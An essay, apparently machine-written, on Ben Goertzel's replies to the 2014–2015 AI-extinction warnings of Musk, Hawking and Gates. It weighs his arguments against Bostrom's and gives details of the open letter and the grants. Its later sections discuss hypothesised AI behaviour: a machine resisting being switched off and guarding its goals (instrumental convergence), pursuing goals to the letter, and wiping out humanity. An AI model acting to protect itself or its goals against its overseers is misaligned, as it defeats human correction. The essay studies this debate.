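# Ben Goertzel's replies to the AI warnings of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, 2014–2015

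## What did Musk, Hawking and Gates warn of, and who was Goertzel?

Between May 2014 and January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates each publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day threaten the human species. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and AI researcher who led an open-source project to build a machine with human-level intelligence, thought they exaggerated the danger. He answered them in magazine pieces, interviews and, at the end of 2015, a long journal essay.

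The AI systems of the time were narrow. Each did one kind of job, such as playing chess, and could not apply what it had learned to another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not have that limit. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* defines it as a machine that can learn new skills efficiently, reason about unfamiliar situations and take knowledge from one setting into the next. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, described a superintelligence as a system that "vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a terrible war from which civilisation later recovered would not count. Hawking talked of "full artificial intelligence", Musk of "digital superintelligence" and Gates of "super intelligence", so a reader has to work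 out from context which kind of machine each meant.

### Five statements in nine months

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used the release of the Hollywood film *Transcendence* to argue that people should not dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Hawking wrote the article, *Stephen Hawking*, with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Independent published it on 1 May. They reasoned that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. A machine that surpassed people could then repeatedly improve its own design, an idea they traced to Irving Good in 1965, and the change might be explosive. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders or develop weapons that people could not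 even understand.

The four scientists distinguished this possibility from nearer problems such as autonomous weapons and economic dislocation. In the short term, they wrote, the effects of AI depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They also thought the potential benefits were huge, including an end to war, disease and poverty. They saw little serious research on the risks outside a handful of nonprofit institutes, and compared this neglect to being told that a superior alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades and replying that we would leave the lights on.

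Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had told the broadcaster CNBC in June that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology. He was blunter in two tweets in early August, which Pasick (2014) reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. In one, he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the other, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that this was increasingly probable. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger one.) Live Science's *Elon Musk* dated the nuclear comparison to 2 August, but embedded copies of the tweet show 3 August, probably because of time zones.

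Musk's most widely reported warning came on 24 October, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether it was close to ready. In the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", maybe national and international, to make sure that "we don't do something very foolish". He added, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and said that the man in the stories with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out. He also said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a puppy dog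 compared with what he was imagining.

Some of the coverage made Musk's remarks about regulation sound firmer than they were. He had expressed a growing inclination towards some oversight, but Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that he had "called for an international regulatory framework". Musk's demon comparison also didn't explain how things would go wrong. He had given an explanation on 6 October at a *Vanity Fair* event, which is listed in a chronology by Emerj, a site that traced his remarks to the original recordings. There he imagined a superintelligence with the goal of getting rid of spam email, and the best way to do that turns out to be getting rid of humans.

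Hawking gave his second warning in a BBC interview, broadcast on 2 December, about the new system he used to speak. Intel had developed the system, which included software that learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported his widely repeated answer to a question about this upgrade, that full AI, if people succeeded in building it, "could spell the end of the human race". He said the primitive AI that already existed had proved very useful, but he feared a machine able to match or surpass people. It would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

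Gates was the last of the three to give a warning, on 28 January 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* printed the exchange. A user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet activity could protect people from it. Gates did not address encryption. He wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be positive if people manage it well, but that "a few decades after that" their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He added that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

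The three warnings were rather different. Only Musk brought up regulation. Hawking described a mechanism, a machine redesigning itself faster than humans could evolve, but proposed no remedy in the BBC interview. Gates gave neither a mechanism nor a remedy, but he said roughly when the trouble would start, after a long period of useful automation. The warnings overlapped somewhat, since Musk also spoke of self-improving machines at the *Vanity Fair* event and Hawking's article with Russell asked for research.

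None of the three put a number on the chance of catastrophe, and in these statements none of them asked researchers to stop. Musk gave 10 million dollars for research on AI safety in January 2015. Two months later he said he was "not against the advancement of AI", but he wanted vastly more effort to go into safety than into making AI more capable.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

The book Musk mentioned in his tweet, published in 2014, made the most systematic case for the worry. Bostrom argued that minds far more capable than ours are possible, that AI is the most plausible route to them, and that the step from human-level machines to vastly superior ones might be quick. He held that intelligence does not guarantee any particular aims, so a superintelligence would by default be a catastrophe unless its makers had chosen its goals with great care. Brundage likened such a machine to a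 genie that does what we asked, not what we wished we had asked. Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, compared our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humans, though, can act first, and Bostrom wanted them to work out how to keep such machines safe before anyone could build one. The book clearly influenced Musk, since Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, reported that he made the August comments after reading it. There is less evidence that it influenced Gates. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015) reported in April that he said he would "highly recommend" it in a conversation with Musk and Robin Li, the head of the Chinese company Baidu. That conversation took place two months after the Reddit session,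 so it does not show that the book prompted his answer there.

Hawking's article with Russell came out before the book, although it listed Bostrom's institute among the few places doing serious research.

### Goertzel's place in the field

Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics in 1989, taught at several universities, and from 1997 worked mostly in companies, beginning with Webmind, a New York firm where he managed more than 80 scientists and engineers. In AI circles he is best known for the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel writes that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him and who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested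 "artificial general intelligence". Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on technology and its risks, and he claims only to have spread it.

Goertzel preferred "AGI" to Ray Kurzweil's term "strong AI", partly because "strong" implied that other AI was weak, which seemed an insult to the people who had built a chess machine as good as Deep Blue. But he acknowledged that "AGI" was flawed too, since no real mind is totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field published in the same month as Hawking's BBC interview, Goertzel (2014) concluded that a finished AGI might be fairly easy to recognise, for instance as a robot that could graduate from school or university, but that measures of partial progress remained controversial. Fortune (2026)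 reported in March 2026 that the term still had no agreed meaning, even as companies together worth more than a trillion dollars were racing towards AGI.

Goertzel was also trying to build AGI himself. OpenCog, which he launched and whose foundation he had chaired since 2008, was a software project open to outside programmers. In Google's *The OpenCog Foundation* (2014), an entry for a student coding scheme, its developers described a framework meant "to one day express general intelligence at the human level and beyond". They contrasted this with most academic and industrial AI research, which worked on more accurate classifiers and more efficient vision systems. In his curriculum vitae, Goertzel (2021) lists the AGI conferences he founded, which grew out of a 2006 workshop in Maryland. He chaired the 2014 meeting in Quebec City, in the month of Musk's tweets, and the 2015 meeting in Berlin.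 From 2014 he was chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, and in the same period he was vice chairman of Humanity+, a futurist nonprofit. A regulator who slowed AGI would have slowed Goertzel's own work, which is a reason to examine his arguments closely but not to reject them.

Goertzel also knew the other side well. In 2008 he was Director of Research at the Singularity Institute for AI, which had grown up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas on the dangers of AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to GreaterWrong's *Ben Goertzel*, the institute and Goertzel's company Novamente were then jointly funding OpenCog, even though he disagreed with the institute's arguments about the need for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would stay reliably on humanity's side. In 2012 he and Bostrom organised a conference at Oxford on the impacts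 of AGI.

### A critic who expected AGI soon

Most of the experts whom journalists quoted against Hawking, Musk and Gates said that the machines they feared were very far off. *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014) quoted Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, who did not expect full AI in his lifetime, and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a Paris specialist who said that Hawking had no data to support his warning. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) drew on interviews with leading researchers, including Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, and reported that their replies shared an emphasis on how long such machines would take to develop. Bengio also suspected, in a remark that Brundage quotes, that growing complexity might halt progress in AI research, and that human intelligence might face the same barrier.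 If so, there might never be a superintelligence to worry about.

Goertzel held none of these views. In *Superintelligence*, his long essay on Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) conceded that the technology was "still pretty far from human-level AGI" but expected it in one to two decades, between about 2025 and 2035. Specialists in the surveys Bostrom cited tended to expect it around the middle of the century. Goertzel, who had helped to run one of those surveys, called the difference pretty minor. He was more emphatic about what would follow. Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world beyond prediction, for 2045. Goertzel sided with Bostrom in thinking the gap would be significantly shorter than those 16 years. Kurzweil, a fellow optimist, also published a reply to Hawking and Musk. But Goertzel reckoned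 that a large share of AI professors, perhaps most, would have sided with sceptics such as Paul Allen, the other founder of Microsoft, who held that the Singularity was far away.

His dates deserve some caution. In 2006 he gave a talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and The New Atlantis (2009) reported him joking three years later that he had seven years left. The ten-year forecast is hard to judge because it depended on people really trying. His 2015 estimate is more modest, and the period it covers has not ended.

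Goertzel accepted much of the alarming argument. In the essay he broke the view that Bostrom shared with Yudkowsky into six claims. He tended to agree that superintelligence is very likely possible, that software able to improve itself is a likely way to get there, and that people would usually find it very hard to predict what such a system would do. He also tended to agree that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals, if free to rewrite itself, would probably end up pursuing different ones. He agreed only partly that its new goals would have little in common with human values. He disagreed that humanity would then quite likely perish, as ants do when someone builds on top of them. This disagreement was "a fairly significant one", he wrote, "since it pertains to the probability of annihilation of the human race".

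## Did Goertzel show that the alarm was media-driven fearmongering?

Goertzel's earlier reply to Musk was much ruder than the essay. Within about a year of Musk's demon remark, he published an article likening Musk to the Taliban on the site of Humanity+, the futurist nonprofit he helped to run. This description relies only on Emerj's *This Might Be the Real Tragedy About Elon Musk's Fears*, which describes two versions of the article but quotes neither. According to Emerj, the comparison was tongue-in-cheek and the article was not hateful, but Goertzel seemed to cast Musk, MIRI and other "AI Alarmists" as enemies of what is right. Some readers of the site objected, and he replaced the article with a milder one. Emerj's account omits whatever reasons he gave, so it is better evidence of his tone than of his argument.

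Emerj accepted disagreement but complained that once people treat someone like Bostrom or Tegmark as the enemy, they care less about finding the truth than about attacking outsiders. Another article on the Humanity+ site was titled "AI Doomsaying is the Self Loathing of Jerks". Some of the fiercest replies to Musk also came from people who, like Goertzel, were heavily invested in building AGI and so had an obvious reason to dismiss worries about it. But Emerj suspected people on both sides of defending what they already believed, and it still recommended Goertzel's papers on AI friendliness.

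### The explanation in the essay

In the essay, Goertzel described a "minor epidemic of pessimism" in the media and among a handful of prominent commentators, so he did not blame journalists alone for the alarm. He did not use the word "fearmongering", and came closest to that charge when he discussed the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. He found it interesting as a thought experiment, but considerably less appealing as a "scare story" in a campaign for tight regulation of AGI.

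Goertzel's explanation of the alarm starts with the recent practical successes of narrow AI, which gave people the impression that much more general machines might be near. When he told people that he was trying to build a machine with human-level intelligence, they used to answer that he was nuts. By 2015 they were just as likely to ask whether Google had already done it the year before, and then whether Hawking was worried that such a machine would kill everybody. Goertzel thought this apparent progress had led Musk, Hawking and Gates to speak out. Peter Norvig of Google had remarked to him that outrage at the failure of AI research had turned quite suddenly into outrage at its possible success.

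Goertzel then traced the ideas to an email list called SL4, where Yudkowsky and a small circle of enthusiasts discussed the dangers of superintelligence in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Yudkowsky's institute later had a lot of contact with Bostrom's at Oxford, and Bostrom gave the ideas the rigour and sober tone that a wider public would accept. Goertzel compared this to what the philosopher David Chalmers had done in 2010 for the idea of a Singularity, which Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil had already argued for more casually. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky had already stated every big idea in Bostrom's book, but he admitted that this was a slight oversimplification and not quite fair to Bostrom, who had contributed many detailed ideas.

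Goertzel argued that the message caught on because, in certain contexts, people pay more attention to bad prospects than to good ones, which is also why films about robots are so often frightening. He added that nothing excites and unites people like a common enemy, even "a purely hypothetical superintelligence". He was mainly criticizing Bostrom, who he thought gave far more space to speculative dangers than to the good that AGI might do. Goertzel cited no research on how readers respond to such material. His explanation is also a little hard to reconcile with his description of Bostrom's book as academic, careful and full of hedges.

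The last part of the explanation is about money. Goertzel called it a "huge win" for Yudkowsky's circle that their ideas had reached Gates, Musk and Hawking, and said it was also a financial win because of Musk's donation.

Goertzel did not answer the three men one by one in the essay. He quoted none of their warnings and cited three news reports for them, from TechCrunch, the BBC and the Washington Post. He summarised all three as a fear that superhuman AIs might "literally annihilate the human race", which is much stronger than anything Gates had written. He mentioned Gates individually only in a passage about how little even Gates or Barack Obama could do to hold back technology, and did not discuss what Gates had suggested about the timing of the danger.

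### The part played by the press

The press helped to spread the alarm. People had worried about advanced AI on specialist websites for years, and Emerj thought the subject became newsworthy only because of Musk's celebrity. His choice of words probably mattered too. In an interview before the August tweets, Musk answered "I don't know" when asked what anyone could do about the danger, and according to Emerj's chronology, his comments drew little attention. But his line about the demon was still widely repeated in the technology press a year later.

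But all three men gave the warnings in their own words, so reporters did not invent them. Press coverage can explain why so many people heard about the danger, and sometimes why they heard an exaggerated version, but not why these men were worried.

Journalists and columnists also made the opposite mistake of dismissing the warnings. Brundage, reviewing Bostrom's book in the journal *Futures*, complained that numerous opinion pieces claimed to debunk Musk and Gates by pointing out how limited existing AI was. He wrote that these pieces often missed the point, because keeping a highly intelligent system safe might be so hard that research should start now, even if nobody could build one for decades. His criticism was not directed at Goertzel and doesn't apply to the essay, since Goertzel expected AGI sooner than most specialists did. But the coverage was not uniformly alarmist, since newspaper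 readers in early 2015 could find plenty of articles explaining why there was nothing to worry about.

### One source or several?

Even if Goertzel was right that the ideas passed from Yudkowsky to Bostrom and then to the celebrities, this would not make the ideas false. Both correct and mistaken ideas can start on an obscure email list and become famous because a billionaire tweets about them. Judging these ideas requires looking at the arguments, which Goertzel went on to do.

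Goertzel's history of the alarm matters in a more limited way, because it bears on whether Musk, Hawking and Gates reached their views independently. If all three had just read the same book, whose author had taken the main ideas from one other person, their agreement would add very little to the case for alarm. Goertzel did not put the point like this, but it is the best use of his history.

The evidence only partly supports this claim. Bostrom's book did reach a large public, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) noted that it had become a *New York Times* best-seller. But Musk had heard about the danger from someone who was building AI about two years before he recommended the book. According to Readly's *The control key* (2023), Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited his rocket factory. When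 Musk explained that settling Mars might preserve human consciousness if a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation ruined the Earth, Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats.

The book also cannot account for Hawking's first warning, which came out before it, and its influence on Gates is unproven. At the start of the essay, Goertzel wrote only that the book "may have been part of" what alarmed the three men.

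It is also hard to credit or blame Yudkowsky alone for the ideas. In an online discussion in 1998, Bostrom doubted that a superintelligence would have to be moral, while Yudkowsky was more inclined to rely on its being moral. Goertzel similarly remembered the young Yudkowsky as more excited than frightened by the prospect of superintelligence, and as becoming more impressed by the difficulty of the problem over time.

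Still, these people were hardly independent of one another. By January 2015 both Musk and Hawking were advisers to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, as CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) mentions. So their warnings should count as more than one opinion, but probably fewer than three.

### The open letter

AI researchers' signatures are a better test of whether the worry was confined to the media and a few celebrities. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Boston, held a three-day conference in Puerto Rico with 79 participants. Its president, Max Tegmark, was one of Hawking's co-authors. The conference produced an open letter, which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had already signed it, and about 8,600 people had signed by the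 end of the year.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the text and the prominent signatories, who include Russell, Norvig, Geoffrey Hinton, all three founders of DeepMind and Tom Dietterich, the president of the main professional association for AI. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio also signed, although journalists had quoted both against the warnings. The list also includes Musk, Hawking and "Ben Goertzel, OpenCog Foundation".

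The signatories agreed that AI could bring huge benefits, that researchers should try to avoid "potential pitfalls", and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The text doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, so signing it didn't imply support for what Musk had said about demons. Someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was tiny could sign it without embarrassment, as Goertzel presumably did.

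The letter does count against one part of Goertzel's description, however. Perhaps only a handful of prominent people were warning that AI might wipe out humanity, but thousands of people, including many of the best-known researchers in the field, thought it was time to work on making AI safe. Goertzel left the letter out of his essay, so its readers would not learn that so many of his colleagues shared this milder concern, or that he had signed the letter himself.

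### Who received Musk's money?

Musk announced his donation of 10 million dollars in connection with the Puerto Rico conference, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited researchers to apply for grants. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), about 300 applicants asked for a total of 105 million dollars. On 1 July FLI announced awards of about 7 million dollars to 37 teams. Not all of this money came from Musk, since Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended 1,186,000 dollars towards the same grants, roughly a sixth of the total.

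Goertzel wrote that Bostrom's book "helped entice" Musk to donate. At the end of the essay he called the money "a fairly direct result" of the book, without having given any further evidence. The book may well have encouraged Musk, but the conversation with Hassabis or the researchers he met through FLI may have too.

Goertzel also wrote that the two largest shares of the funding went to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and to MIRI, in that order. He was right about the first, since Bostrom's $1.5 million grant was more than four times as large as any other. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described what appears to be the same award, a grant of £1 million, as shared between Bostrom's institute and CSER in Cambridge.

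He was wrong about MIRI, at least by any ordinary count. Its largest grant, for work on aligning superintelligence with human interests, tied for fifth among the individual awards. A second grant, for a project called AI Impacts, brought MIRI's total to $299,310, still less than Russell received for a single project at Berkeley. Goertzel may have been counting groups connected to MIRI as well. The Center for Applied Rationality, which he described as a MIRI spin-off, received $111,757. Including that grant puts the total above Russell's, but Stanford's researchers together received more.

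| What is counted for MIRI | Dollars | Who received more |
|---|---:|---|
| Its largest grant | 250,000 | Individual grants to Bostrom, Russell, Francesca Rossi (Padova) and Percy Liang (Stanford) |
| Both of its grants | 299,310 | Researchers at Oxford, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, added up by university |
| Both grants plus the Center for Applied Rationality | 411,067 | Researchers at Oxford and Stanford, added up by university |

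Even with his error corrected, Goertzel had a point about influence. Bostrom's institute and MIRI together received about a quarter of the money, which is a lot for two small organisations whose ideas most AI researchers had ignored a few years earlier. But this doesn't show that anyone raised the alarm to get funding. Musk was giving money away, and Yudkowsky had been making his case for more than a decade before the grants existed. Goertzel himself did not accuse Bostrom or Yudkowsky of bad faith. He wrote that they seemed to be ethical people who genuinely wanted the best for humanity.

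Most of the remaining money went to university researchers, often for work that had little to do with superintelligence. Dietterich received $200,000 for research on AI systems that can detect anomalies and explain themselves, and Michael Wellman of Michigan received the same amount to study AI threats to the financial system. Another $136,918 went to a project on human control of autonomous weapons, and $69,000 to one on AI and the future of work.

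## Do Goertzel's arguments against the danger hold up?

Goertzel accepted most of the six claims that he attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but he doubted the last one, that a superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. That claim relies on a comparison with ants under a construction site. Goertzel answered that humans have not made ants obsolete, so superhuman machines need not make humans obsolete, and that such machines might go somewhere people could not detect. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, used ants to argue the opposite. Construction workers destroy whole colonies without hating them, because they are more powerful and want something else. Both are right about ants, but humans all live on one planet, so their position is more like that of a single colony than that of ants in general.

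### The Scary Idea

Goertzel had argued about the danger of AGI with people at the Singularity Institute for years before 2010, when commenters on his blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it didn't kill everybody. Goertzel (2010) named their view in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*. The Scary Idea is the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

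Goertzel could find no clear argument for the claim in print, so he assembled one from conversations with people around the institute. Its premises were that a mind picked at random would rarely be friendly, that human values are complex and easy to get wrong, that an AGI might improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it (a "hard takeoff"), and that this would probably end badly unless the AGI was provably friendly from the start. He found the first premise reasonably plausible and was much less convinced by the others. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real machine safe, since the proof would depend on current physics and on a precise definition of safety that nobody has.

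In the 2015 essay he reduced the argument to three steps:

1. Many possible minds would be far more powerful than humans and indifferent to them.
2. It is possible (or highly probable) that the AGIs people build, and the descendants of those AGIs, will be indifferent to humans.
3. Advanced AGIs that are indifferent to humans will probably do things that are bad for humans.

Goertzel thought the claim about possible minds was hard to dispute, and that nobody could know what indifferent AGIs would do. The dispute is about the middle step and which of the two words in it is right.

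### "Possible" and "probable"

Goertzel complained that people worried about AI argue that a catastrophe is possible and then talk as if it were probable. His best example came from a class on the Singularity that he and his father taught at Rutgers University in 2010. By his account, a guest lecturer from the institute, Anna Salamon, told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random would almost never be friendly. He objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and she fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and the stakes were high.

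He told this story to Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, in a written exchange that began in January 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser conceded that many people at the institute held the Scary Idea and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction.

The complaint works less well against Bostrom. In 2010 Goertzel had named him among the knowledgeable thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea. By 2015 he thought Bostrom had presented it more rigorously than anyone at the institute, though he granted that Bostrom never stated outright that an ordinary AGI project would probably kill everyone. Goertzel's evidence was mostly the book's tone. One chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and there is no matching chapter about utopia. Bostrom also wrote that in a very fast takeoff nobody would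 notice anything unusual until "the game is already lost", and Goertzel asked why the arrival of a new kind of mind should be a game against us. This is fair criticism of the book's balance, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

An improbable danger can also deserve a lot of attention. If an outcome would kill everyone, even a chance of a few per cent is alarming, and Goertzel acknowledged that Bostrom might answer this way. He was understandably annoyed that people at the institute retreated to a weaker claim without admitting they had given up the stronger one, but the weaker claim is still a reason for caution.

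### Minds that people build and teach

Goertzel's main reason for thinking that AGIs might not be indifferent to us is that we will design and raise them. He wrote that "an artificial mind engineered and taught by humans is not random", and that its descendants aren't either.

Goertzel was therefore dismissive of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an aim. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. According to the thesis, a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island.

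Goertzel objected to the words "in principle". He pointed out that the laws of thermodynamics permit your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, yet nobody worries about it. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds would be likely to have in practice. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he proposed the rival "Interdependency Thesis" that intelligence and final goals are "highly and subtly interdependent" in the real world.

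Bostrom had already conceded part of this. In a footnote, he explained that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects humans. He used the thesis to argue against inferring that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good because it was intelligent. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* argued that the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks great intelligence tells us something about a machine's goals. In another comment, a reader suggested that it does, because evolution tends to produce large-scale cooperative systems and not arbitrary goals. That is true up to a point, but cooperation within a group need not extend to outsiders, as with ants and their prey.

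Goertzel was right that the orthogonality thesis doesn't establish how likely an AGI is to have harmful goals. But his appeal to teaching is reassuring only if the AGI retains what it is taught, and he had agreed that a self-modifying AGI would probably abandon its initial goals. Its upbringing might still influence its later goals, but he gave no argument that this influence would be strong enough or would lead to goals people would like.

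### Would a machine protect itself?

Bostrom thought he could predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal. If the goal lies some way in the future, the machine can help to achieve it by still existing then, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It also has a reason to keep its final goal unchanged, because a future version with a different goal would not pursue the present one. More resources would usually help too. Many different final goals therefore give a machine reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence.

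Goertzel compared Bostrom's claim that AIs with a wide range of goals would seek survival and power to a dog predicting that every future super-dog will live for sex, meat and running around in fields. He argued that evolution gave those two drives, survival and the pursuit of power, to animals struggling over resources. Steve Omohundro had made an argument similar to Bostrom's in 2008, and Goertzel thought it worked only for a population of separate AIs in competition, whereas future minds might merge. Even in a competition, he added, the winners might be systems willing to build successors quite unlike themselves. He also complained that Bostrom's "wide range" could mean 90 per cent of possible goals or 0.01 per cent.

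Goertzel's charge that the warnings project human drives onto machines is mostly wrong. Bostrom wrote that a machine need not value its own survival for its own sake. He observed that people don't have a "drive" to fill in their tax returns, but most have good reasons to do it whatever else they want from life. Muehlhauser replied that the argument needed only a machine that makes plans, not a population of rival AGIs. Goertzel's own point about successors does depend on competition, though he considered competition unlikely.

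His complaint about the "wide range" is better. Nobody knows how many of the systems people build will have stable, long-term goals to protect, and Bostrom's argument largely wouldn't apply to a system without them. Goertzel expected advanced minds to outgrow fixed goals. He had told Muehlhauser this in 2012, and he later connected the idea with David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's work on open-ended intelligence.

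### Goals met to the letter

Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. For example, a machine whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If its makers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

Goertzel agreed that no short formula can capture human values. But he thought this was a problem for one kind of AI, which maximises an explicit measure of success set by its programmers. Another kind might absorb complex values by living and working with people, without anyone having to write them down.

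But absorbing values can also go wrong, and Goertzel admitted that such an AI "could still learn the wrong lessons". His own project, OpenCog, didn't clearly count as the safer kind of AI either. He described it as far more goal-driven than any human, although he expected its formal goals to guide its behaviour rather than dictate it.

How much a mistake in a machine's values matters depends on how closely they have to match ours. Torres compared a nearly correct set of values to dialling nine of the ten digits in a phone number, which doesn't get you someone 90 per cent like the person you wanted. In 2010 Goertzel had taken the opposite view, that human values are fairly robust because they have changed many times and already exist in many forms. They have survived those changes, but so far humans have made all of them.

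### The Mickey Mouse goal

Goertzel thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to devote itself to an extremely stupid goal, such as turning the universe into paperclips. He defended this view at greatest length against Muehlhauser, using Mickey Mouse instead of paperclips as the example.

Goertzel had long defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He noticed that a machine that rearranged every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would count as very intelligent by this definition. But the goal seemed stupid to him and "somehow out of harmony with the Cosmos".

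Muehlhauser replied that he didn't know what this meant. The goal was stupid by Goertzel's standards, he said, but a machine with different goals would not share those standards. He suggested dropping the word "stupid" and asking the simpler question of whether a machine whose goal was to make Mickey Mouse shapes would decide to change that goal. He thought it would not, because changing the goal would mean fewer Mickey Mouse shapes.

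Goertzel then made a better argument. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with other kinds of intelligent activity, so perhaps no real system can be both highly intelligent and strictly governed by such goals. If other processes also shape what a system does, its goals might drift as it interacts with the world, and he suspected that systems would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but added that the institute had none for the opposite view, even though it paid people to think about such things full-time.

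In the second half of the exchange, Goertzel applied the same reasoning to a machine built only to calculate the digits of pi. He said such a machine would very likely "get its initial goal subverted" and end up with a less idiotic one. One reader replied that many intelligent humans happily spend their lives working on pi. Muehlhauser was still confused about why a machine would abandon a goal it had a reason to preserve.

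Bostrom's paper slightly supports Goertzel. Bostrom listed cases in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals, for instance to make its promises credible to others, or because it already wanted to become more compassionate. He also noted that humans often seem happy to let their values drift. So a machine's first goal might well change over time.

But even if Goertzel was right that goals drift, a machine that loses interest in Mickey Mouse may become interested in something else that leaves no room for people. To argue that it would probably not harm us, he needed to show that goals tend to drift towards ones that are good for humans, and he offered only an intuition about that.

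### Does uncertainty favour Goertzel?

Goertzel acknowledged that his views rested more on intuition than on argument. He told Muehlhauser, "In my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition." At the end of the 2015 essay, he called the odds of AGI killing everyone "not that high" but gave no number, although he had criticised Bostrom and Yudkowsky for writing "probably" instead of giving one.

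Not knowing the odds is as good an objection to confidence that extinction is unlikely as it is to near certainty that it will happen. The two possible mistakes also differ in whether they can be corrected. If people delay AGI for no good reason, some will die of diseases it could have cured, as Goertzel pointed out in 2010, and the world will go without its help against other dangers. But they can still build it later, whereas they can't recover from building an AGI that kills everyone.

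Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it was "most probably" going to destroy humanity. That is a very high threshold, and he didn't say what he would do about a one-in-five chance. He also observed that a rough intuition is enough to start a project, whereas stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This accurately describes democratic politics, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the project is.

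### Testing for a treacherous turn

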